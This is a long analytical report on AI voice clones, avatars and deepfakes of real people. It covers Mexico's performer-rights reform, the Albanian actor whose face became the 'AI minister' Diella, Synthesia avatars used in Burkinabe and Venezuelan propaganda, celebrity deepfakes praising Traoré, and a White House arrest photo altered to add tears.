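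Article 118 is badly drafted. It gives performers a right against AI clones and identifiable simulations of their voices, unless the conduct is parody, satire or creative imitation, or has the aim or effect of replacing the performer's work. Read literally, the last exception removes the right when a clone replaces a performer's work, which is what the actors had protested about. Legislators evidently meant the opposite, since the committee report, as quoted by El Cronista, describes the prohibited conduct as making clones that replace professional work or mislead. A court would probably follow the legislators' intent, but a defendant could exploit the wording.

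A family with a good claim against a public body would have few ways to enforce it. The law firm Galicia's *AI Oriented Amendments to the Federal Labor Law* (2026) explains that the fines of about 587,000 to 4.7 million pesos ($34,000 to $273,000) apply to breaches committed for profit. INE sells nothing, so it would probably escape them. The copyright office offers free mediation and arbitration, but both are voluntary, so the family's remaining option would be a lawsuit.

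The reform does cover dead performers, though awkwardly. The holders of a performer's rights, who may be the heirs, can give or refuse consent, although relatives' consent has the limits already seen in South Korea. For the length of protection, article 87 refers to article 122, which Congress left unchanged. That article protects performances for 75 years from the first recording, performance or broadcast, not from the performer's death. A narration recorded in 1996 would be protected until 2071. It is less clear when the term starts for a voice, which has no date of first recording, or for a clone built from forty years of work.

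People who are not performers may have lost some legal protection. Galicia notes that statute and case law protected any person's image and voice before the reform, whereas article 87 now covers only performing artists, a category that excludes extras. If a Mexican ministry cloned the voice of a nurse or a dead soldier, the family would have to look for protection outside that article.

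## Albania's "AI minister" and the actor who lent her face

Anila Bisha, an Albanian film and theatre actor, agreed in writing to let the state copy her face and voice. The South Korean ministries and Mexico's electoral institute had no agreement with the people whose likenesses they used. Bisha and her government disagree about what her agreement covered. She says she lent her likeness for a help desk. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a member of his cabinet.

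### From help desk to cabinet

In early 2025 Bisha recorded material for Diella ("sun"), a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the state's online portal for documents and other services. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) built the assistant with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026). *The woman fighting to reclaim her face from Albania's 'AI minister'* (Citizen Digital, 2026) describes how Bisha stood for hours and talked without stopping so that the developers could capture every mouth movement and sound. Within a few months the assistant had handled nearly a million interactions and issued over 36,000 documents, and people congratulated Bisha on it.

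Rama began his fourth term that September. He announced that Diella would be the minister for public procurement and would make state tenders "100 percent corruption-free". On 18 September (the date given in an AFP caption carried by Black Belt News Network), parliament watched a video in which the avatar, in traditional Albanian dress, told members it had come to help people, not replace them. Bisha had thought the appointment must be a joke when she first heard of it from the prime minister's announcement, and she cried when she saw the speech.

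In a video on social media, the television host Blendi Fevziu soon named the actor whose face was used, according to Periskopi's *Sunday, new virtual minister with the face of a popular actress*.

In October, Rama took Diella to the Berlin Global Dialogue conference. The avatar gave a talk about putting trained AI teams in every ministry, and Rama added that "she is my daughter and she is very loyal to her father", according to Tirana Times' *Albania's AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026). Bisha was disgusted when he also told a Berlin audience that month that Diella was pregnant and would have 83 children, one for each of his members of parliament.

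She says the contract expired in December. That month, the head of AKSHI went under house arrest over alleged links to the manipulation of government tenders. Special prosecutors also indicted Rama's deputy, Belinda Balluku, for interfering in infrastructure tenders, which she denies. Bytyci and Goga (2026) noted in *Albanian actor sues government for using her image as "AI minister"* that in February 2026 the government's website still showed Diella's picture in the first row of the cabinet, next to Rama's and Balluku's. Seven months later, the agency that built Diella, supposedly to guard against corruption, was under investigation for alleged tender-rigging, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026).

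### The court cases

Bisha spent months asking the government for a meeting and got no reply. In the second week of February 2026 she asked the administrative court in Tirana to suspend the use of her likeness until it could hear the full case. The court refused on 23 February. Her lawyer, Aranit Roshi, said they would file the main suit within days and claim one million euros in damages. Bisha said she would go to the European Court of Human Rights if she had to.

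That refusal is the latest known ruling in her case. The press did not report the judges' reasons, but a court that refuses an interim measure has usually not decided whether the conduct was lawful. It is unclear whether a court has since heard the claim for damages or the two sides have settled.

Roshi defended the sum of one million euros by comparing it with the penalties of up to 21 million euros that state institutions can face for breaches of personal data. The comparison is weak because those penalties are meant to deter institutions, while damages compensate a person for what she lost. Bisha would need to show lost work or injury to her reputation or feelings.

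Bisha was not part of a second case, which thirty-nine opposition lawmakers brought to the Constitutional Court. They asked it to annul parts of the presidential decrees that had installed Diella along with the rest of the government, arguing that these created a ministerial structure with no basis in law. The court rejected the request by a majority on 8 October 2026, as Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026) reported. It found that the lawmakers lacked standing and that the disputed provisions had no independent legal effect for it to review. It also stressed that using AI cannot create, transfer or replace public powers. A month later, Koha Jonë's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e 39 deputetëve të PD për ministren virtuale* (2026) summarised the court's reasoning that the decrees had not created a new ministry.

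So the decrees stand, but the ruling did not touch the question of whether the government may use Bisha's face.

### The contract, term by term

Public knowledge of the contract comes from Bisha, her lawyer and press accounts of the lawsuit. Manjola Hasa, who heads the government's media agency, said that the claim had no basis and that a court should decide, according to Vox News' *The government reacts after actress Anila Bisha requested the suspension of "Diella"* (2026). The government's press office told Reuters that the lawsuit was "nonsense". The government has not said which words in the contract permitted its actions, so the replies suggested below are hypothetical.

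No report names the body that signed the contract with Bisha. The Tirana Times reports that she is suing the Council of Ministers, AKSHI, Rama and a state-owned company called Apel, while Vox News mentions only the Council of Ministers and AKSHI. If AKSHI or Apel signed alone, Bisha can argue that she gave permission to an organisation that runs a website, not to the cabinet. The government could reply that her client was the state as a whole. She has said that the contract obliged "state institutions" to protect her data. If the contract itself uses that plural, it slightly favours the government's reading.

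Bisha says she agreed to only one use of her likeness, as a digital assistant on e-Albania. This may be her strongest point because it doesn't depend on politics. If the contract limited the avatar to the portal, showing it in parliament or in Berlin broke that limit, whatever the avatar said. If a clause let the government promote the service, it could defend a conference appearance as promotion, but a speech as a minister would be much harder to defend that way.

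Reports differ slightly on when the contract ended. Vox News describes a one-year contract signed a year before the lawsuit, so it would have run until about February 2026. Bisha told AFP that it ended with 2025, and Courthouse News' *Actor behind Albania's AI 'minister' wants her face back* reports the same. Both versions put the parliament video and the Berlin trip within the term, so the dispute over those months is about whether the contract allowed such uses. By the time the court ruled, the contract had expired or was about to, and after that Bisha can object even to the original help-desk assistant. The government could argue that the one-year term limited only how long she had to work for it, and that it could keep using the finished avatar. A contract can be written either way, and nobody has quoted the relevant clause.

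Neither side has disclosed the actor's fee, which might help a court judge how broad the licence was. A modest sum for a year on a government website would suggest that neither side thought the deal covered a political figurehead, while a large one would make a broad licence more plausible.

**Transfer and ownership.** Bisha found that AKSHI had filed what AFP calls a patent on her image and voice without telling her, and she says this has affected her ability to work. Patents protect inventions, so the filing was more likely a trademark or design registration. Its effect is unclear. A right in the drawn character Diella would leave Bisha free to act under her own name, but one broad enough to cover her face might discourage advertisers or film producers from hiring her. It is also unknown whether the contract let AKSHI register anything or transfer the avatar to another body.

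The only safeguard the actor has mentioned is the duty to protect her personal data, which includes her image and voice. She takes this as a promise not to misuse them, but the government could read it more narrowly, as a promise to protect the recordings from leaks and theft. No account mentions a duty to delete the recordings or the avatar when the contract ended. Deletion matters more for an avatar than for a film because AKSHI can keep making the avatar say new things, whereas a studio that keeps an old film can only show the existing scenes.

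### Why a minister is different from a clerk

A help-desk assistant helps everyone get documents such as birth certificates, including people who voted against Rama, so an actor can lend her face to it without anyone inferring how she votes. A minister, however, belongs to one government and speaks for it, so anyone who recognised Bisha in the parliament video saw her apparently taking a side. For viewers who thought she had agreed to it, the video was a synthetic endorsement.

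People treated her differently after Diella's job changed, even though the face, voice and name stayed the same, which is good evidence that the two roles are different. Before September she got congratulations, but afterwards she got online harassment and unwanted attention in the street, where people called her Diella and treated her as one more minister. "People who don't like the prime minister hate me," she told AFP. An actor has professional reasons to care, since she needs audiences of every political opinion to accept her in other parts.

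Rama's jokes made matters worse for reasons that had little to do with procurement. The 57-year-old actor heard her prime minister tell a foreign audience that a figure with her face was his loyal daughter and was carrying 83 children for his party. It is hard to imagine an actor agreeing to that in a contract to help citizens print certificates.

The government's best reply is that Bisha lent her face to Diella, a character the state had designed and named, and an actor who takes a part does not usually control the plot. The government could also argue that the new job extended the old one, since awarding contracts is administrative work and every party says it wants honest tenders. Rama also told everyone that the minister was software, so no sensible viewer could think that Bisha herself had joined the cabinet.

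The comparison with a part in a drama is the most serious of these points, but an actor in a long-running series reads each script before she performs it, and she can refuse or resign if she can't stand what her character has become. Bisha had no script to read because nobody needed her in the studio. An avatar takes away the actor's chance to refuse, so her contract has to provide it.

All parties may want honest tenders, but the claim that this government was achieving them was Rama's own. The Constitutional Court's reasoning also weakens the government's case. If the decrees created no ministry and AI cannot hold public powers, then Diella's title was largely publicity for the cabinet, which is a political use of Bisha's face. The government could reply that Bisha's role never changed because Diella never legally became a minister, but Bisha is complaining about what the public saw.

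Albania was open about using AI, unlike INE, whose thank-you video simply sounded like Lavat. But this openness did little for Bisha, because viewers who know that the minister is an avatar and recognise the actor behind it will naturally assume that she agreed to the role and was paid for it. To correct that impression, the government would have had to say that she had no part in the speech and had not approved it. A notice that the speech was computer-generated would not be enough.

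The government could also have easily replaced her face. The software that answers questions is separate from the figure that speaks the answers, so an invented face and voice would have worked just as well. An Associated Press report in the San Mateo Daily Journal says that OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT voice called Sky in 2024 after the actor Scarlett Johansson said it sounded "eerily similar" to hers. OpenAI said the voice was not Johansson's, whereas nobody disputes whose face and voice the Albanian government used.

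### Clauses that would have settled it

A page of plainly worded contract terms could have prevented most of this. The clauses below are an invented example, and their periods and sums are negotiable. "The state" means AKSHI and the Council of Ministers, both of which would sign.

1. **Permitted roles.** The state may use the actor's face and voice only for an assistant that helps people use e-Albania. It may show the assistant on the portal and in advertisements for the portal. Any other title, office or task needs a new signed agreement with its own fee.
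2. **Scripts.** The actor must approve every speech or video before the state publishes it. She has five working days to answer, and silence means no. The state does not need approval for the answers that the assistant composes for individual users, but it must restrict them to questions about public services and send her a sample every month.
3. **Political use.** The state may not show the avatar in parliament, at a party event or in an election campaign. It may not present the avatar as a member, supporter or relative of any government, party or politician. The actor can lift this ban in writing for one named occasion at a time.
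4. **Other users and ownership.** The state may not lend, sell or transfer the avatar to anyone else, and may not register the actor's face or voice as its property.
5. **Expiry.** Permission ends on 31 December 2025. This applies to the finished avatar as well as to new recordings, and the state must take the avatar off the portal that day unless the two sides have signed a renewal.
6. **Deletion.** Within 30 days of the end, the state and its suppliers must delete the recordings, the voice model and the avatar, and a named official must confirm this in writing. The state may keep videos it has already published as an archive, but may not use them again.
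7. **Withdrawal.** The actor may withdraw with 60 days' notice if she repays the fee for the remaining months. If the state breaks clause 1, 3 or 4, she may withdraw at once and keep the whole fee, and the state must pay her a fixed sum for each day it goes on using the avatar.

Clause 1 would have required Rama's office to call Bisha before the announcement in September 2025. She might have refused, and the government would have needed another face for the minister, or she might have accepted for a higher fee and a veto over the speeches. Either answer would have avoided a lawsuit.

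Clause 7 includes a daily payment because in February 2026 a court refused Bisha's request for a suspension, which left her with no quick way to make the government stop using the avatar. A sum that grows every day gives a ministry a reason to take the avatar down without a court order. The actor also doesn't have to prove how each appearance harmed her.

The clause on scripts is the weakest of the seven. An assistant that handles a million conversations cannot wait for an actor to approve each sentence, and a monthly review of samples will find an embarrassing answer only after someone has received it. An actor who wants full control over her words should not lend her face to a chatbot. But the uses that upset Bisha most were prepared performances for an audience, which are easy to submit for approval. Diella's reported banter with officials on stage falls between these two cases, and clause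 3 would have prevented most such events.

A government would probably resist clause 5 because it would not want to change the face of a popular service after a year. A longer term with a renewal fee would address that concern. Deletion removes the means of making new videos, though it will not recall existing copies of the parliament video. European data-protection law may give Bisha further rights over her recordings, regardless of the contract.

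No contract clause could have stopped Rama from making the pregnancy joke, because he made it in his own voice. If only AKSHI had signed, he could also have said that the ban on presenting Diella as a relative did not bind him. The Council of Ministers, which he leads, therefore has to be a party. If it had signed, his remark in Berlin would have put the government in breach, and Bisha could have withdrawn permission to use her face the next morning.

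## Hired actors whose avatars praised foreign governments

Bisha knew which government was using her face, but actors who pose for an avatar company usually can't know who will use their avatars, because the company offers them to all its subscribers. In early 2023, anonymous customers of Synthesia, the London supplier, made its avatars praise the military rulers of Burkina Faso and play down poverty in Venezuela. Three men who had posed for Synthesia later told the press how they felt about this use of the avatars.

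### From the studio to a stranger's script

Avatars that any subscriber can use are called stock avatars. A custom avatar shows one particular person, normally the customer or a colleague.

Posing for a stock avatar takes about half a day, according to The Star's *They sold their likeness to AI platforms* (2025). The actor stands in front of a green screen, reads from a teleprompter and displays different emotions, so that the software can later fit the face to any script in any language. The actor also signs a licence, which at Synthesia lasts three years and is granted for a flat fee, according to Voica's *Synthesia launches talent experience program* (2025), written by the company's head of corporate affairs. A subscriber picks a face, a language and a tone, and types the script. A subscription cost $30 a month in early 2023.

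The actor and the subscriber each have a contract with the company, but not with each other. The actor does not see the script or learn who wrote it. Only the company's moderators can block a script before it becomes a video. In early 2023, Synthesia had tens of thousands of customers and a four-person moderation department, according to Popular Science's *This fictitious news show is entirely produced by AI and deepfakes*.

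Some licences exclude very few uses. Adam Coy, a New York actor, sold the company MCM a year's use of his face and voice for $1,000. His partner's mother later came across his avatar claiming to be from the future and predicting disasters. His contract allowed this because it excluded only pornography, alcohol and tobacco. Simon Lee, a South Korean actor, found his avatar posing as a surgeon to sell dubious cures, and his contract prevented him from having the videos removed. The lawyer Alyssa Malchiodi told The Star that many such contracts grant worldwide, irrevocable rights.

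### "Alisha" and the Burkina Faso junta

Synthesia's avatars had appeared in propaganda by late 2022. *Deepfake It Till You Make It*, a report by Graphika, which investigates influence operations, describes how a pro-Chinese operation promoted videos with AI news presenters. Graphika called the presenters fictitious people. Their names and jobs were invented, but their faces probably belonged to real people, because Synthesia builds its avatars from footage of paid actors.

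In a video that spread on WhatsApp in January 2023, a woman with an American accent introduces herself as Alisha, a pan-Africanist. She asks the people of Burkina Faso to support "the authorities of the transition", the army officers under Captain Ibrahim Traoré who had seized power in September 2022. In a second video, several avatars read the same script. Vice's *Someone Made AI Videos of ‘Americans’ Backing a Military Coup* (2023) established that both videos came from Synthesia.

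Ibrahima Maiga, who calls himself a political scientist and had posted in support of the new regime, put the second video on Facebook on 23 January. He told Vice that he had found it on WhatsApp and had not known it was AI-generated. He appears to have deleted it soon afterwards.

Synthesia identified and banned the user who made the videos, but refused to say who it was. Some people on Twitter blamed the Wagner Group, the Russian mercenary company, without evidence. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1091* (2025) still lists the source as unidentified. The videos favoured the junta, but no published evidence shows that it ordered, paid for or posted them.

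Tracy Harwood, a professor of digital culture, said she would be surprised if the videos fooled anyone. They were still embarrassing for Synthesia, because one of the same avatars had appeared in the company's own publicity, assuring viewers that Synthesia's moderators made it "impossible to spread misinformation".

Victor Riparbelli, the chief executive, said in the company's defence that the scripts contained no explicit language and that a moderator would need to understand the subject deeply to see the problem. His argument had some merit, because a real American could have said every sentence. The main falsehood was that an American called Alisha supported the junta, which a moderator would not find by checking the script for false facts.

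### House of News on Venezuelan state television

A few weeks later, videos from a YouTube channel called House of News Español reached Venezuelan state television. In one, a blond avatar that Synthesia calls Noah asks in American English whether Venezuela is really as ruined as the media claim. About half of it is phone footage of someone discussing the price of carnival packages at tourist resorts. The video had 270,000 views by the time Vice reported on it. In another, a presenter called Emma accuses the opposition's interim government of mismanaging $152 million and concludes that Venezuelans do not feel there is any opposition to the government, according to The Irish Times' *Deep fake news videos ramp up misinformation in Venezuela* (2023).

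Minor pro-government personalities shared the videos as favourable coverage from the foreign press. Hosts on state television then played them directly from tweets. Adrián González, who heads the Venezuelan fact-checking group Cazadores de Fake News, said this let the hosts avoid responsibility, since they could say the videos came from social media. The presenters spoke broken English, but the videos had Spanish headlines and subtitles. González said the videos were made for Venezuelans, who do not really notice the bad English, though people abroad might.

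State television aired the videos, so the state is responsible for broadcasting them, but nobody has established who ordered them. González suspected an organised strategy but told Vice he could not attribute the videos to Nicolás Maduro's government. Other accounts are less careful about attribution. Semafor's *AI avatars are spreading pro-Venezuela propaganda* (2023) describes Synthesia's software as widely used for "government sponsored propaganda", and International Business Times' *Actor Sells Likeness To AI Firm* says governments themselves are using Western actors' avatars to simulate foreign support.

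At first, Synthesia did not confirm that the videos broke its rules. Shortly after Vice published its report, the company said it had banned the user and was urgently reviewing its moderation. YouTube suspended five accounts that had shared the videos, including House of News.

### What three of the actors had agreed to

Dan Dewhirst, a British actor, had misgivings about the Synthesia job but took it at the height of the pandemic, when acting work had dried up and he had bills to pay. In 2023 he learned that his avatar was presenting Venezuelan propaganda. "I'm literally the face of fake news," he said, as Far Out's *How did British actor Dan Dewhirst become the face of Venezuelan political* reports. He described Venezuela's president as personally using his video, which goes further than the evidence.

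Connor Yeates, a British actor and model, signed a three-year contract for €4,600. He told The Guardian in 2024 that he had been sleeping on a friend's sofa and needed the money. His avatar then appeared in videos promoting Traoré. The Star reported that he discovered the videos in 2022, but they came out in January 2023, so 2022 is more likely the year he signed.

Mark Torres, a creative director in London, spoke to The Guardian just after seeing one of the clips for the first time. He said he had never felt so violated, and that his image was promoting military rule in a country he hadn't known existed. "People will think I am involved in the coup," he said, according to Futurism. Synthesia banned the user behind the Burkina Faso videos in early 2023 and could have warned Torres then, but his shock suggests that it did not.

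Dewhirst reports the most concrete harm. He says the episode badly damaged his mental health and may have lost him clients. The loss of clients would be hard to prove, because actors rarely hear about the jobs they weren't offered. Torres's fear is also reasonable, because his colleagues in London would recognise him even if viewers in Ouagadougou took him for an American activist.

All three men had agreed to let strangers write scripts for their avatars, so their complaint is narrower than that of Lavat's family in Mexico. They had not agreed to political propaganda, which Synthesia's terms already prohibited in 2023. But subscribers made that promise to Synthesia, not to the actors. To sue a subscriber, an actor would first have needed the subscriber's name, which Synthesia would not give to the press.

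Synthesia's spokesperson told The Guardian that the company explains its terms, technology and safeguards to actors at the start. That is a fair answer to anyone who says they did not know how avatars work, but a weaker one to Dewhirst, because an actor who is told about safeguards has good reason to rely on them.

### Synthesia's present rules

Voica told The Star that the videos got through partly because moderators had not been catching material that was accurate but polarising, or that contained exaggerated claims or propaganda. The company has since introduced new procedures.

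In October 2024, Synthesia limited political content to customers with an enterprise account and a custom avatar (Voica, 2024, *Introducing new guidelines for political content on Synthesia*). Enterprise customers go through identity checks, and the avatar's face must belong to someone who agreed to represent that customer. Synthesia also reviews the content. Making a video like Alisha's from a cheap anonymous account is still against the rules, as it was in 2023, but a verified political customer, which could be a government, now has a permitted way to make political videos. This is better for stock actors because such a customer has less reason to use their faces.

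In *Disagreeable Content*, Diaz-Gomes maintains a help page for customers that applies the same restriction to breaking news and current events. Stock avatars may still present verifiable political history without interpretation, and enterprise customers may use them for internal company news. House of News would clearly break these rules, though a moderator might approve its video about Venezuela's new baseball stadium as tourism or sport.

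Synthesia's *Acceptable Use Policy* is less strict than the announcement. It bars stock avatars from television programmes, news broadcasts, political campaigns and commentary on politics "absent written consent from Synthesia". The policy requires consent from the person shown in a custom avatar, but does not mention consent from the actor shown in a stock avatar.

Another clause prohibits using a stock avatar in a way likely to make viewers think that the real actor holds the stated opinions, including political ones, but it makes an exception for enterprise plans. An enterprise customer would still need Synthesia's written consent for political commentary, and an actor's own licence may contain further limits. Even so, an actor who read only the public policy could not be sure that his avatar would never appear to express his own political views.

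Actors can now opt out at any time, and Synthesia then deletes their avatars, according to Voica. This prevents new videos but does not remove existing ones, so it would not have taken Yeates's face off WhatsApp. Synthesia also requires a separate release before a customer makes content for broadcast. That rule applies to customers, and Venezuelan state television may not have been one, since it took the videos from Twitter.

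Synthesia's basic pay for actors is still a flat fee. In March 2025 the company set aside shares worth $1 million for selected actors, whose options vest monthly over up to four years. It chooses actors whose avatars have been popular with customers or have featured in its marketing, so the scheme does not compensate anyone for misuse.

Synthesia's rules also do not cover other platforms. The Star reports that an AFP journalist got an avatar on a competing service to say outrageous things.

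### Union terms

Dewhirst has called for "cast iron safeguards" across the industry. A single actor with bills to pay has little power to demand them, which is a good argument for collective bargaining.

The American actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, struck for 118 days in 2023, with protection from AI a major issue, according to *Support Artists Not Algorithms*. The settlement included new rules on the use of AI. Sean Astin, who now leads the union, describes its concern as payment and permission. In September 2025, SAG-AFTRA (2025) said that the makers of Tilly Norwood, a computer-generated "actor" reportedly looking for an agent, had trained the program on the work of countless performers without permission or compensation. Equity, the British actors' union, also objected to Norwood.

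The men in the Synthesia cases had been asked for permission and paid, so those two demands would not have been enough to protect them. They also needed limits on how customers could use their likenesses, and a right to find out who had broken those limits. A union agreement can include such terms, but it binds only the employers who sign it. The strike settlement was with film and television producers, and Synthesia says it has no plans to make entertainment.

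### Pop stars and the Pope praise Traoré

In 2025 Traoré's admirers moved from unknown faces to famous ones. Hundreds of AI videos presenting him as a pan-African hero have spread since late April of that year, according to the BBC's *Burkina Faso* (2025). In one, set to a sung prayer for Traoré's protection, Beyoncé climbs onto an armoured vehicle in combat gear. Others use Rihanna, Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez. Pope Leo XIV also appears to praise him, according to eNCA's *Fake AI videos of R. Kelly, pope spread cult of Burkina junta*, as does Donald Trump, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Deepfakes are helping Africa's strongmen stay in power*.

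None of these people had licensed anything to the makers, so the makers had no contract to misuse. The singer R. Kelly, whose likeness sings a tearful prayer for Traoré at a piano, is serving 30 years in an American prison for crimes that include the sex trafficking of minors, which makes him an unlikely choice for a propagandist seeking a respected supporter. New Lines Magazine's *Africa's AI Strongmen* found that channels reuse the same lyrics with different stars, which suggests that the makers care more about famous voices than about the value of any particular endorsement.

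Traoré is also a frequent subject. More than 26 million people have watched or shared a speech on colonialism that he never gave. One viewer commented that if this was AI, "then let AI lead us". John Mutuma, a law student in Nairobi, told New Lines Magazine that he shares such videos even when he knows they are not real, because they express something he believes.

Fiction labels can also disappear as a story spreads. A story about a flight attendant who orders Traoré out of his business-class seat carried a notice that it was fiction and got 4.5 million views. The BBC found that many YouTube channels then retold it as a real incident.

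### Who makes the celebrity fakes

Only one maker, a 33-year-old Nigerian named Oguji Nnamdi Kenneth, has explained himself in any detail. His R. Kelly video has been viewed 1.8 million times. He told the BBC that he admires Traoré, that he earned $2,000 from the video through YouTube, and that people should know it is AI. Other accounts sell courses on how to profit from viral AI videos. The Institute for Security Studies reports that the largest numbers of posts building up the Traoré myth often come from outside Burkina Faso. This evidence is consistent with a market in which fans and opportunists make propaganda for money.

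An anonymous Burkinabe communications specialist told AFP that some of the people spreading these campaigns work for the junta's Rapid Communication Intervention Battalions, which the specialist called a "digital army" led by Ibrahima Maiga, an activist based in the United States. Maiga is probably the man who posted the avatar video in 2023, but this does not show that he or the junta commissioned it. Human Rights Watch's *Burkina Faso's Junta Escalates Attack on Information* confirms that the battalions exist and that pro-junta activists in them flood social media with coordinated messages, but it does not mention celebrity fakes.

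The Africa Center for Strategic Studies, a US-government-funded research institute, goes further, saying that Traoré's two brothers run the campaigns about his achievements with support from Russian advisers. AFP's Burkinabe source ruled out direct Russian influence and said that Russia only amplifies the message. DAIDAC's *The Propaganda Machines Selling Burkina Faso as Africa’s Economic Miracle*, an investigation of channels that invent business deals for Traoré, found copied scripts and coordinated upload times but no direct link to Russian operations. Leaked Russian memos show large spending on propaganda in Africa, but Africa Confidential's *Propaganda swamps social media but Moscow fails to sway the juntas* (2026) finds that the memos exaggerate Moscow's influence over the juntas.

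The junta may be willing to fabricate information. In July 2026 Reporters Without Borders alleged that the defence minister, Célestin Simporé, had ordered a false rumour, according to PlaneteAfrique's *Désinformation au Burkina* (2026). The allegation does not concern the videos of singers or the Pope. Olaigbe (2026) writes in *The cyber-fueled cult of Ibrahim Traoré* that Traoré has used deepfakes to hide his record, which includes suspending the constitution. He has certainly benefited from them, but the best-documented payment for the celebrity videos is the $2,000 that Kenneth says he earned from YouTube.

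## The White House's altered arrest photograph and invented hockey quotation

In early 2026, White House accounts published an arrest photograph of the civil rights lawyer Nekima Levy Armstrong with tears added to her face, and a video in which the ice hockey player Brady Tkachuk appears to insult Canadians. Neither had agreed to this use of their likeness. Because White House accounts published both items, they are much easier to attribute than the celebrity videos that praise Captain Traoré. Nobody has shown that his government made or ordered those videos.

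### Two versions of one photograph

On Sunday 18 January 2026, about 40 people interrupted a service at Cities Church in St Paul, Minnesota, to protest against one of its pastors. He was also a senior official in Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that detains and deports immigrants. Eleven days earlier, an ICE officer had shot dead a Minneapolis woman, Renee Good. Levy Armstrong, a former president of the Minneapolis NAACP, helped lead the protest, and federal agents arrested her on 22 January.

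That morning the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, posted a photograph of an agent leading Levy Armstrong away with her hands behind her back and a neutral expression on her face. About half an hour later the White House account posted an altered version in which she has tears running down her face, according to CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest*. The caption announced the arrest of a "far-left agitator" for "orchestrating church riots". Vice President JD Vance reposted the altered version.

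The White House did not disclose the change. NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist* describes the image as highly realistic, with no watermark or other sign of editing. According to *White House alters arrest photo of ICE protester*, X users added a note that disclosed the change and pointed readers to Noem's unedited version.

CBS News put the two pictures side by side, and they appear to match in everything except the face. Two separate shots of people walking would differ at least in the position of an arm or a foot, so one picture must be an edited copy of the other. Other evidence shows that the crying version is the copy. For *White House Doctored Photo With AI*, The Intercept used several image search engines and found the earliest instance of the calm version in Noem's posts and of the crying version on the White House account. Noem also had no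 motive to make a woman whose arrest she was publicising look calmer. Levy Armstrong's lawyer, Jordan Kushner, says he was present and that she was "calm, rational, and dignified". When reporters asked the White House about the picture, it did not claim that she had cried.

Her husband, Marques Armstrong, filmed the arrest. *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images* (Brook and Raza, 2026) describes his video, which runs for more than seven minutes. In it, she asks the agents to treat her with dignity, and they handcuff her and lead her to a vehicle. She never appears to cry. One agent is also filming, with a phone. When she objects, the agent tells her that the recording is "not going to be on Twitter" and adds, "We don't want to create a false narrative." It is not known whether Noem's photograph came from that phone.

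Levy Armstrong could not respond to the post on the day it appeared because she was in jail. Her first response was an audio message recorded the next morning during a phone call with her husband. She released his video later that day.

Her lawyers later told the court that the White House version, which adds the tears, also darkens her face. If someone did that to a Black defendant on purpose, it was a racial insult as well. But Nair and colleagues found that image models often make changes nobody requested, so the model could have darkened her face while adding the tears. The White House is responsible for publishing the image in either case.

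### The SynthID dispute

Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at Berkeley, told CBS News that it was not clear how the editor had altered the image, but that AI was likely. The Intercept checked the picture with SynthID, Google's watermarking system, which initially indicated that Google's AI had manipulated it. After publication, The Intercept ran more tests at Google's request and got conflicting results, including one that indicated the picture was authentic. Google told The Intercept that it was looking into the conflict, but never explained it. The Intercept revised its article and headline on 24 January.

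Without an explanation from Google, any account of the cause is a guess. The testers may have checked different copies of the file. Compressing, cropping or screenshotting an image changes its pixels, which can move a score near the detector's threshold from one side to the other. The software that turned the score into a written answer may also have misreported it. The word "authentic" suggests this, because a missing watermark cannot prove that an image is authentic. The first result may also have been a false alarm.

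Gowal and colleagues reported about 1 false alarm per 1,000 unmarked images, and 2 misses per 10,000 marked images after ordinary alterations or 2 per 100 after the harshest. Suppose The Intercept had run two independent tests and got one positive and one negative result. If the file had been through ordinary alterations, those results would be about five times as likely for an unmarked image as for a marked one. If it had been through the harshest, they would be about twenty times as likely for a marked image. Whether the results point to a marked image therefore depends on how each copy had been altered, which nobody has published. The tool that The Intercept used may also have performed differently from the version in the study.

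The dispute over which company's software altered the picture matters little here, because Noem's original shows that somebody altered it. If Noem had not posted the original, the public would have had to weigh contradictory scans against the husband's video, and the White House could have said that the tears came at a moment he did not film.

### What happened in court

The Department of Justice's *UNITED STATES vs. Levy-Armstrong et al* lists the charges as conspiracy against the right of religious freedom and interference with that right at a place of worship. The second charge comes under the Freedom of Access to Clinic Entrances Act of 1994, which Congress passed in response to violent protests at abortion clinics. The act also protects churches. The government appealed against the order releasing the first defendants, lost on 23 January and obtained an indictment on 29 January. A new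 indictment in February named 39 people, and the court dismissed the case against one of them in March. The remaining 38 have pleaded not guilty, according to MPR News' *Cities Church defendants head to court to challenge charges* (2026).

Defence lawyers disagreed about how much the photograph would matter. Kushner told CBS News that it was prejudicing the jury pool. Jeffrey Lichtman, a defence attorney not involved in the case, told The Intercept that some people might read a weak and frightened face as a sign of guilt, and that he would use the picture to argue that the prosecution was political. Ron Kuby, a civil rights lawyer, did not expect the photograph to lead to a dismissal or a meaningful sanction. He thought the real outrage was that the government had turned a disorderly conduct case into a federal prosecution.

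So far Kuby's prediction seems more likely to be right. In a motion quoted in Raw Story's *White House shamed in court for using deep fake*, Levy Armstrong's lawyers cited the altered photograph as evidence of the government's bad faith. They asked the court to lift the conditions of her release, which required her to get permission to travel out of state and barred her from having a gun in her home. Co-defendants released on 30 January faced no such restrictions. Her lawyers suggested that the events of that week might have influenced the court to treat the co-defendants more leniently. This is speculation, and there is no stronger known evidence that the photograph affected a ruling.

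NACDL's *United States v. Levy-Armstrong et al*, a list of filings kept by an association of criminal defence lawyers, runs to mid-October 2026. None of the listed court orders appears from its title to concern the photograph. The list includes joint motions to dismiss the case for vindictive and selective prosecution and for outrageous government misconduct, both of which the government opposed. A vindictive prosecution is one the government brings to punish someone for exercising a right. The photograph is weak support for that argument because it shows that the White House press office wanted to humiliate Levy Armstrong, while the defence has to show why prosecutors charged her.

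One co-defendant, the former CNN anchor Don Lemon, uses a different post in a similar way. In *Don Lemon's Motion to Dismiss the Superseding Indictment for Vindictive Prosecution*, he cites the White House's 30 January message about his arrest, which put his picture under the words "When life gives you lemons". He complains that the post mocked him, not that it altered his picture. His evidence bears more directly on motive because he also quotes the president and senior Justice Department officials attacking him before the indictment.

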